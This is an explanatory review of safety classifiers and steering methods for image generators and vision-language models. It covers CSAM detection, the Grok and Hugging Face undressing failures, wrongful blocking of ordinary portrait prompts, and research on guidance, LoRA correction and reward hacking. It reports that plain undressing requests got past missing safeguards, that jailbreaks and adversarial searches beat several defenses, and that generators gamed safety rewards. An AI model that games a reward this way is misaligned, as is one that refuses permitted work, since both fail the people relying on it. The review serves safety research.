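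In an early evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive. For example, if the old tool flags 1,000 images, of which 200 are abusive, the new one flags 520, still including about 200 abusive ones, so the abusive share rises from 20% to 38%.

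In this example, the number of innocent images flagged drops by 60%, from 800 to 320. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports the 48% as a reduction in false flags, but false flags must fall by more than that, because the 48% applies to all flags and the number of correct ones hardly changes.

The comparison doesn't give the classifier's recall. If the old tool missed a third of abusive images, the new one would miss about a third as well.

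Early partners measured other things. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) relays their results:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

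The figure from fal is a kind of precision at a strict threshold, SafetyKit's is recall for one type of image, and the share of cases that lead to a ban depends on invideo AI's rules as well as on the classifier. These results are therefore not interchangeable.

#### Why ranking differs from blocking

To block images automatically, an operator has to choose a threshold, and the system immediately blocks every image that scores above it. A review queue depends only on the order of the scores. If a team has time to review 500 images a day, it examines the 500 with the highest scores. Halving every score would not change the queue, but a service that blocked everything above 0.8 would stop blocking anything.

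The harm from a mistaken flag also depends on what the system does with it. Sending an innocent photograph to a reviewer takes up some of their time, but automatically banning the parent who took it and reporting them to the police could cause severe harm. At fal, reviewers did not confirm 28% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Some of those images may have been illegal material that was already known, but with that many unconfirmed cases, the flags are a poor basis for automatic accusations. They still save reviewers from searching through mostly innocent uploads. OpenAI says people must still review the classifier's results, and it does not offer the tool to individual developers without training in this kind of review.

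If uploads double and the team stays the same size, reviewers reach a smaller share of the ranked queue, and an abusive image with a middling score may wait indefinitely. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* says that the company's human experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. They can therefore correct false alarms but can't find what the classifier missed.

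The order of the review queue may not match the urgency of the cases. Google's Content Safety API gives higher priority to images that are more likely to be abusive, so an unmistakable but old picture could come before an ambiguous one of a child who is in danger now. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its classifier that covers additional internal signals for severe subcategories, known limitations, and performance across demographic groups.

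*Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (Tech Policy Press, April 2026) argues for model cards because tools with the same purpose can fail in different ways. Some developers train a classifier on real abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, since possessing abuse images is illegal in most cases. This combination can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit.

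An image generator can't rely on a review queue alone, because it has to show or block each picture within seconds. It can block the picture first, and people can examine the account later.

### When no classifier runs

In January 2026, users of the social network X flooded Grok, xAI's chatbot, with requests to edit photographs of real people. The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* reports that a simple text command could replace someone's clothes with a bikini or lingerie, and that one user found Grok also produced such images of children. The company acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said it was urgently fixing them.

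That phrase does not specify what went wrong. A classifier may have misjudged these requests, which would call for better training or a lower threshold. It may instead have correctly applied a policy that banned nudity but allowed bikinis, and the policy would need new rules. Or no classifier may have covered photo edits at all, and the system would need a working filter. Users sent plainly worded requests for days, so occasional classification errors seem the least likely explanation.

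The evidence from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, points more clearly to missing safeguards. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing models there. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* (2026) reports that the researchers asked each model, without disguising the request, for a topless version of a person with the same pose and face, and seven complied. Hugging Face's policies forbid sexual images made without consent, but the lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, said that platform-level protections were largely absent and that many developers had not added their own.

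AI Forensics also set up image-editing apps on the site that recorded requests without producing any pictures. The apps received more than 1,000 prompts in seven days. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual prompts were attempts to undress someone (about 61% of all prompts). Nearly 7% of the undressing requests, or roughly 40, involved children. The share of undressing requests may be inflated because people who got no picture may have tried again, and the results come from apps that the researchers designed.

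If real apps receive a mix of requests similar to this one, even a moderately accurate filter would be worth having. If a filter caught 90% of the undressing requests and wrongly flagged 5% of everything else, about 97% of its flags would be correct.

AI Forensics recommends that Hugging Face filter prompts and scan output across its platform. This would protect people from misuse of apps on the site, but anyone who downloads a model can run it elsewhere without these checks. In the European Union, the AI Act has banned "nudification" apps since 2 December 2026.

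### Whether undressing requests are easy to classify

Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that platforms that fail to stop requests to undress real people in photographs have chosen not to. He built a classifier for these requests in about an hour, using real examples from X. It covers direct commands such as "strip", euphemisms such as "reveal what's hidden", hypothetical questions, and requests in several languages. It applies only to edits of photographs of real people, so it doesn't block sexual content in general. The underlying model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters. It takes a written policy as input and classifies content in under 200 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card.

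Willner co-founded Zentropi, which develops the system, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He reports that the classifier performs well on the examples from X but gives no recall or false positive rate. He had not tested it on a second dataset, where he expects somewhat lower accuracy, but he argues that an operator could fix the gaps by revising the policy.

He observed that users hardly bothered to disguise their requests, which supports the case for a filter but also limits what his test can show. People had little reason to disguise requests that already worked. Once a filter blocked those requests, some people would try other wording, and the examples collected beforehand would no longer be typical.

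These objections are about how well a filter would keep working, not whether a platform could have had one. AI Forensics used one plain request, the kind that Willner's classifier targets. A platform that let such requests through because it had no filter can't blame the difficulty of classification, even if a determined minority would have bypassed a filter.

### Legitimate pictures that services block

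A service can also refuse harmless prompts. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber reports that from 15 July 2026 Google's Flow service refused ordinary prompts for commercial portraits. "Portrait of a smiling woman on a white background" worked, but "Portrait of a smiling woman holding a notebook" failed with a message that the result might violate Google's policies, as did prompts for a businesswoman in an office and a farmer in a wheat field.

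No plausible policy forbids the notebook. The two prompts are like a contrastive pair in which the added detail should make no difference, so a malfunction or an unreliable classifier probably caused the refusal. The user can't tell which, because the message doesn't include the rule or the stage at which the service refused.

Artists and shops report similar problems. In *False Positive in Image Safety Filters*, an artist complains that Google's AI Studio blocked work based on his own paintings and his photographs of a river estuary. *Nano Banana Pro*, another forum post, describes filters that block whole categories of clothing and force small businesses back to slow and expensive photo shoots. A third complaint, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, concerns sleepwear.

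These posts show that wrongful blocking harms users, but not how common it is. People whose requests succeed have no reason to write to the forum, and Google's reviewers might have defended some of the decisions. Only the operator has the data to measure the rate.

Some legitimate work would stay blocked even if every classifier were perfect. OpenAI's system card lists religious satire among the content that its image safeguards should prevent. When the system refuses a cartoonist's drawing of a religious figure, that counts as a success in testing, although many newspapers would consider the drawing legitimate. A better classifier would enforce this rule more reliably, so only a change of policy would help the cartoonist.

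Clothing is harder, because the policy itself has to separate requests that look alike. A developer who replied to the sleepwear complaint was building a virtual fitting room, where customers try on clothes in their own photographs. A narrow filter like Willner's should pass a catalogue photograph of an invented model in pyjamas. But a customer who tries on lingerie in her own photograph sends almost the same input as someone who puts a colleague in lingerie without asking. To allow one and block the other, the shop would have to verify who is in the photograph and whether they agreed, for example by having customers take the picture live in its app.

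## Steering a model from its own safety signals

Steering uses a safety signal to change what a generator produces, so that a request for a nude portrait might return a clothed one. A filter leaves the generator unchanged and blocks the picture, so the user gets nothing. Filtering only requires deciding whether a picture is unsafe, but steering also requires a way to use that decision to produce a better output.

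Developers can use safety signals to steer a model in three main ways. They can reward the model during training for outputs that score as safe, use the safety score to adjust an image during generation, or monitor the model's internal state as it writes and correct it when the text is about to turn harmful.

Most of the work on images uses diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several dozen steps. At each step it predicts the noise in the current picture, using an embedding of the prompt (vectors that represent its meaning). Well before the last step, subtracting all the predicted noise at once gives a rough preview of the final image.

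### A safety score as a training reward

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a safety reward. The generator draws several images for the same prompt, and a scoring model gives each a reward r. The system then compares each reward with the group's mean and standard deviation:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps behind images with a positive A and less likely to repeat the others. If four images score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the best one has an A of about 1.4 and the worst about −1.4.

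The reward comes from a CLIP-style model, which represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. The safety direction, v, is the average vector of some safe descriptions minus the average vector of some unsafe ones. If a prompt's vector z points away from v, the system treats the prompt as unsafe and replaces z with z + 0.5v, rescaled to length 1. The reward is the similarity between the image's vector and this new vector, so an image gets a high reward if it matches a safer version of the prompt.

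The table shows results on 4,703 prompts meant to produce inappropriate images, except for FID, which was measured on a separate set of ordinary captions. FID is a common measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better.

| Version | Body parts detected by NudeNet | Images flagged by Q16 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 646 | 48.9% | 37.35 |
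| Main version | 31 | 18.07% | 52.28 |
| Version with unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 33.43% | 48.50 |

The summary of *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports 15 detections and 18.07% together, but the two figures come from different versions of the model. NudeNet's count also includes feet, bellies and armpits, which exaggerates the difference between 31 and 15 detections. Without those, the original model has 304 detections and the two trained versions have 4 and 3. The two trained versions are about equally good at removing nudity, but the main version is much better at avoiding other harmful content.

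Both versions have a worse FID than the original. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images and regard it as a shift in style rather than a direct measure of quality. The main version's accuracy in drawing the requested objects, colours and positions rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, but its training included more than 7,100 similar prompts. A version trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.12%.

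Good scores on safety and quality may not last. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety-trained image generators, cites studies in which unsafe content resurfaced after harmless fine-tuning. This matters most for models that anyone can download and modify.

### A safety score as guidance during generation

Guidance leaves the generator's parameters alone. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adjust the prompt's embedding while the picture is forming:

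1. Compute a preview of the final image from the current noisy one.
2. Calculate the preview's safety score, g. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence in each exposed body part it detects. For violence, it is minus the preview's CLIP similarity to a violent description.
3. Calculate how small changes to the prompt's embedding, c, would change g.
4. Move the embedding in the direction that raises g, so that c becomes c + ρ∇g, where ρ sets the strength.
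5. Carry out the denoising step with the new embedding, and continue.

A threshold determines how violent a preview has to look before the system intervenes. These are the results for FLUX, a newer image generator, on prompts designed to produce violent images:

| Threshold | Safe images | Similarity to the unguided image | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 11% | | 56.58 |
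| 0.20 | 28% | 0.85 | 56.59 |
| 0.18 | 53% | 0.70 | 56.52 |
| 0.16 | 70% | 0.60 | 57.77 |

Stronger guidance made more images safe but changed them more, and it barely degraded ordinary images. The violence test is better evidence than the main nudity test because its judge, GPT-4o, had no part in the guidance. In the nudity test, NudeNet both guided the images and graded them.

The method takes more memory and time because the system has to calculate gradients through the generator. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, memory use rose from 8.2 to 45.4 GB, and the time to generate four images rose from 15.8 seconds to between 23.9 and 50.8 seconds. Lower numerical precision halved memory use.

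#### Why a good ranking is not enough

Sorting a review queue requires only the order of the scores, but guidance also depends on how steeply the scores change. Na and colleagues demonstrate this with points on a plane instead of images. The unguided points cluster around (1, 0), the safest point is (1, 2), and correct guidance should centre the results on (1, 1).

Na and colleagues compare two safety functions that rank every point identically, exp(−d²/2) and exp(−d⁴/2), where d is the distance from the safest point. Guidance applied directly to the points depends on the steepness of the function's logarithm, which is d for the first and 2d³ for the second. At the starting centre, where d = 2, the first function therefore pulls with a strength of 2 and the second with 16. Guidance with the first led the points to the correct region, but guidance with the second distorted the result. Adjusting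 the condition, which in this experiment is the starting centre, was less sensitive to this error in steepness than adjusting the points, so Na and colleagues adjust the prompt's embedding.

*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) takes its safety score from general pretrained models. Its method divides each image's probability by p^λ, where p is the estimated probability that the image contains the unwanted concept and λ is the guidance strength. With λ = 1, this favors an image with p = 0.1 over one with p = 0.9 by a factor of nine. It also favors an image with p = 0.001 over one with p = 0.01 by a factor of ten, although both are almost certainly harmless. The guidance can therefore keep changing images that need no correction unless it is switched off.

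#### Learning how strongly to intervene

A fixed strength is too weak for some images and too strong for others. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) therefore keeps the generator frozen and trains a small controller to choose the strength. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the controller acts every fifth step, out of 50. A small network trained on the combined scores of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation classifier estimates how unsafe the final image will be. The controller then picks a strength between 0 and 1.

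To find what to suppress, the system compares the noise predicted for an unsafe description with the noise predicted for no description. It removes only the components that the user's prompt shifts in the same direction. During training, the controller is rewarded for lowering the unsafe score at each step and penalized for strong interventions. It receives more reward at the end if the picture is safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt.

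| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Unsafe, ordinary harmful prompts | Unsafe, adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 41% | 49% | 14.43 |
| SAFREE, an earlier method | 21% | 20% | 17.12 |
| Learned controller | 21% | 17% | 15.76 |

The controller's main advantage over SAFREE is image quality. A fixed strength of 0.5 gave a worse FID of 17.21, which supports adapting the strength to each image. Still, about a fifth of the harmful prompts produced unsafe images, so a service would also need to filter the output.

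Han and Lee also simulated an attacker who starts with a harmless prompt, swaps in a harmful one partway through and alters the unfinished image. When the swap came halfway through, the controller reduced the share of unsafe images from 72% to 33%. When it came with 15 steps left, the rate was 48%, because the controller had less time to make corrections. Someone with this much access could probably switch the controller off, so the test is better evidence of how quickly it reacts than of how secure it is.

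Many guidance methods use the same description of unsafe content to define what to avoid, detect it, correct it and decide when to stop. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) identifies this as a weakness and separates the four tasks. It reports stronger suppression of unsafe content without loss of quality on harmless images.

### Correcting an answer as the model writes it

A vision-language model can begin a harmless answer and drift into a harmful one. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the answer as it forms. It adds a recognizer and a LoRA, a set of extra parameters, to a frozen model. The recognizer estimates whether the next token is likely to make the text unsafe, and the LoRA redirects the answer when active.

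The recognizer reads the vector at the last token and returns a probability of danger. A probability above 0.8 counts as a warning and switches the LoRA on for the next eight tokens. Another warning during that time restarts the count. For example, a warning at token 20 switches the LoRA on for tokens 21 to 28, and another at token 25 extends this to token 33. The LoRA can't change token 20, because the model has already computed the probabilities for it. While the LoRA is off, the model computes each token exactly as the original would.

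Ma and colleagues took harmful answers from the SPA-VL dataset, located the point where each turned unsafe, and trained the recognizer to flag it. They used a stronger model to replace the rest of each answer with a transition, such as "I should stop here", and a safe continuation, then trained the LoRA to write both.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B. The MSSBench column covers one of the five safety tests. In MSSBench, the image determines whether a request is dangerous.

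| Version | Average of five safety tests | MSSBench | Average of three general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.56 | 52.33 | 67.85 |
| SafeRI | 88.88 | 56.92 | 67.64 |
| Same LoRA, always on | 89.41 | 66.12 | 60.44 |
| Preference training | 88.85 | 57.81 | 44.95 |

Switching the correction on only when needed kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the general ability. The improvement is small partly because the original model already scored above 90 on four of the five tests. MSSBench had the most room to improve, but a model that always refused or always helped would score about 50 there, so the selective version's 56.92 is still poor. The always-on version scored nine points higher with the same correction, which suggests that the recognizer misses many dangers that appear only in the picture.

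The results also depend on the threshold. At 0.7 instead of 0.8, the average over five safety and general benchmarks fell below the original model's. Ma and colleagues chose 0.8 using benchmarks on which they also report the main results, so the gain may be smaller on other benchmarks. SafeRI offers little protection against a persistent attacker. It reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreaking method after ten attempts only from 25.3% to 24.1%.

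In two of the safety tests, 4% to 8% of activations were false alarms. A false alarm is less disruptive here than in a blocking system because the original model resumes after a few tokens. On 20 harmful requests, SafeRI took 8.9 seconds per answer, and the original model took 7.5.

### Choosing the kind of intervention

SafeRI decides when to intervene but can apply only one correction. JudiAct, the guard that He and colleagues trained, chooses among their four actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. It checks requests or finished answers and doesn't read the generator's internal state.

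JudiAct writes three short notes, covering what the input establishes, what condition governs the help, and how the rules apply. It then reads the notes alongside the original input and picks an action. If it picks "warn" before generation, the answering model is instructed to give limited help with a warning. "Review" produces a request for clarification. In the last stage of training, the system swaps one note at a time and rewards versions that make the correct judgement more likely.

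Placing JudiAct in front of Qwen3-VL-4B cut the success rate of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench from 40.78% to 25.30% and raised the average score over nine benchmarks of safety and usefulness from 72.33 to 78.89. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, which can only pass or refuse a request, reduced harm more, but it lowered the average on the four benchmarks of helpfulness and context from 67.15 to 47.84. JudiAct raised that average to 69.77.

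These results only slightly favour a choice of actions. The best two-label guard averaged 77.47 over the nine benchmarks, just 1.4 points behind. JudiAct also lowered the share of safe and useful answers on SIUO's harmful combinations from 47.31% to 43.71%.

He et al. tested such combinations by pairing each of two images with each of two requests, much like the bleach and water example above. In 19 of 60 groups where the effect of changing the request depended on the image, JudiAct judged the combined risk correctly for all four pairs. The model it was trained from did so in none of the 60.

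### Whether a readable signal gives control

SafeRI uses an internal signal as an alarm. A more direct approach is to edit the signal itself, in the hope that removing the internal trace of harm will make the answer safe. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, separate four questions about such signals:

- Can a simple classifier read a safety state from the model's internals?
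- Does the signal depend on the image and text together?
- Does editing the internal state change the signal?
- Does the same edit leave harmless inputs alone?

One study examined LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5-9B using examples of implicit harm, which neither the image nor the text shows openly. Its classifiers labelled inputs as harmless, openly harmful or implicitly harmful.

#### Reading the signal

Park and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the vectors at layer 24 of each model. One probe read the full internal state, h. The other read what was left after subtracting the states for the image alone and the text alone:

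r = h(image and text) − h(image) − h(text) + average harmless state.

They tested each probe on a random split of the data and on a split that kept related examples together. They also removed the image or the text and recorded the probability the probe still assigned to implicit harm.

| Model and state | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, related examples held out | Probability, text only | Probability, image only | Signal depends on both |
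|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, full | 91.3% | 33.4% | 0.870 | 0.000 | 12.5% |
| LlavaGuard, after subtraction | 98.3% | 98.4% | 0.017 | 0.000 | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full | 87.7% | 88.2% | 0.824 | 0.287 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after subtraction | 63.0% | 64.2% | 0.716 | 0.600 | 21.0% |

The Qwen probe was accurate on both splits, but its output barely depended on the image. It gave implicit harm a probability of 0.812 with the image and 0.824 without it. In LlavaGuard, the subtracted state gave 0.862 for the full image-text pair and close to zero for the text alone. Some of this difference may come from the method, since the subtraction is meant to remove what each input contributes on its own.

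#### Editing the signal

A model's internal state is hard to edit selectively because each number in it helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the state as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is trained to reconstruct the original state from this list. Because so few features are active at once, each often corresponds to something fairly specific. Here the autoencoder turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, with at most 128 active.

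Park and colleagues ranked the features by how strongly they responded to the combination of image and text, then set the top ones to zero. Another classifier scored the result. The table gives its average probability of implicit harm on implicitly harmful inputs and of "harmless" on harmless inputs. A selective edit should lower the first probability and keep the second high.

| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard, implicit harm | LlavaGuard, harmless | Qwen3.5-9B, implicit harm | Qwen3.5-9B, harmless |
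|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 99.4% | 91.9% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% | 97.1% | 12.3% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 86.8% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 100% | 0% | 70.5% | 5.6% |

Park and colleagues could edit LlavaGuard selectively by removing four to eight features, but not by removing one or sixteen. They found no such range for Qwen. Deleting 5% of Qwen's ranked features lowered its signal from 88.7% to 12.3%, but deleting 20% left it at 69.4%.

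The narrow range in LlavaGuard is partly due to the order in which features were removed. Zeroing one lower-ranked feature removed the signal and left every harmless input classified as harmless. Removing the average difference between implicitly harmful and harmless states had the same effect and doesn't require an autoencoder. For Qwen, removing this difference weakened the signal but cut the probability of "harmless" on harmless inputs to 3.7%.

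All these figures describe a classifier that takes the edited features as input, so deleting those features unsurprisingly changes its output. The decisive test is whether the model's answers change too.

#### The effect on answers

Park and colleagues ran that test only on LlavaGuard, removing the selected directions from its internal state as it generated text. They used 200 pairs in which the image and text are each safe but together call for caution, and 200 harmless pairs. On the first set, the share of harmful answers fell from 95.5% to 92.0% as judged by GPT-5.2, and from 91.0% to 83.5% as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither judge found any failures on the harmless pairs, before or after the edit.

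With the edit, LlavaGuard gave 7 fewer harmful answers by one count and 15 fewer by the other, and a change of 7 in 200 could be chance. Park and colleagues point out that the edit used while the model generated answers was weaker than the one in the internal tests, and that later computation can compensate for a change at one layer. LlavaGuard was also an odd choice for this test because its developers trained it to rate images, not to answer users. Qwen, a general model, would have been more informative.

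The study suggests that detecting a model's safety state doesn't guarantee the ability to control it. Qwen's state was easy to detect but not to edit selectively, and an edit that erased the signal in LlavaGuard barely changed its answers. But Park and colleagues tested only two models with different purposes, mainly one type of feature, and one layer. Other features or layers might give better control over Qwen. Their tests also require access to a model's internals, which outside users of closed models don't have.

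SafeRI shows that a readable signal can be useful even if it can't be edited cleanly. It made Qwen3.5-9B safer by using the signal to decide when to act and a separately trained LoRA to change the answer. Its weak result on MSSBench would make sense if Qwen's internal safety signal depends mostly on text, as Park and colleagues found.

### Satisfying the score instead of the policy

A generator steered by a classifier can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a nudity detector misses nudes painted in oils. A generator rewarded for passing the detector could learn to draw clothed people, as intended, or to draw nudes as oil paintings. Both earn the reward, so the detector's score can't distinguish them. This problem is called reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimizing an imperfect substitute for the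 real goal in a way that worsens performance on that goal.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes image-quality reward scores that rise while people judge the images to be worse. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example of an image that was optimized for one such score and rated highly but ignored details of the prompt.

Kumar and colleagues provide the clearest example with a safety reward. They trained one version of their generator with a reward that only penalized images for resembling unsafe prompts. Its average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but its FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49. The generator had largely avoided the penalty by producing bad images. Their main reward, which also steered the generator toward a safe target, achieved an unsafe score of 0.002 with an FID of 98.52. The failure therefore came from the design of the first reward,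 not from safety rewards in general.

Han and Lee also tested for a subtler failure, in which images stay unsafe but fool the detectors used in training. They evaluated the same method with Q16, which was not used in the reward, and the unsafe share fell from 43% to 20%, a drop similar to the one measured with the training detectors. This is good evidence that the controller did more than learn to fool those detectors, although Q16 dates from 2022 and may miss some of the same unsafe images.

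Deliberate optimization found weaknesses, however. The small network that estimates danger during generation normally missed 4% of unsafe cases. It missed 13% when Han and Lee searched for changes that would produce unsafe images while keeping the network's danger score low, and 17% when they attacked the network and the controller together. Training a generator against a detector also searches for low-scoring outputs, though less directly, so a low score after training is weaker evidence of safety than the same score before it. A stronger check would have people compare a sample of the steered images with the written policy.
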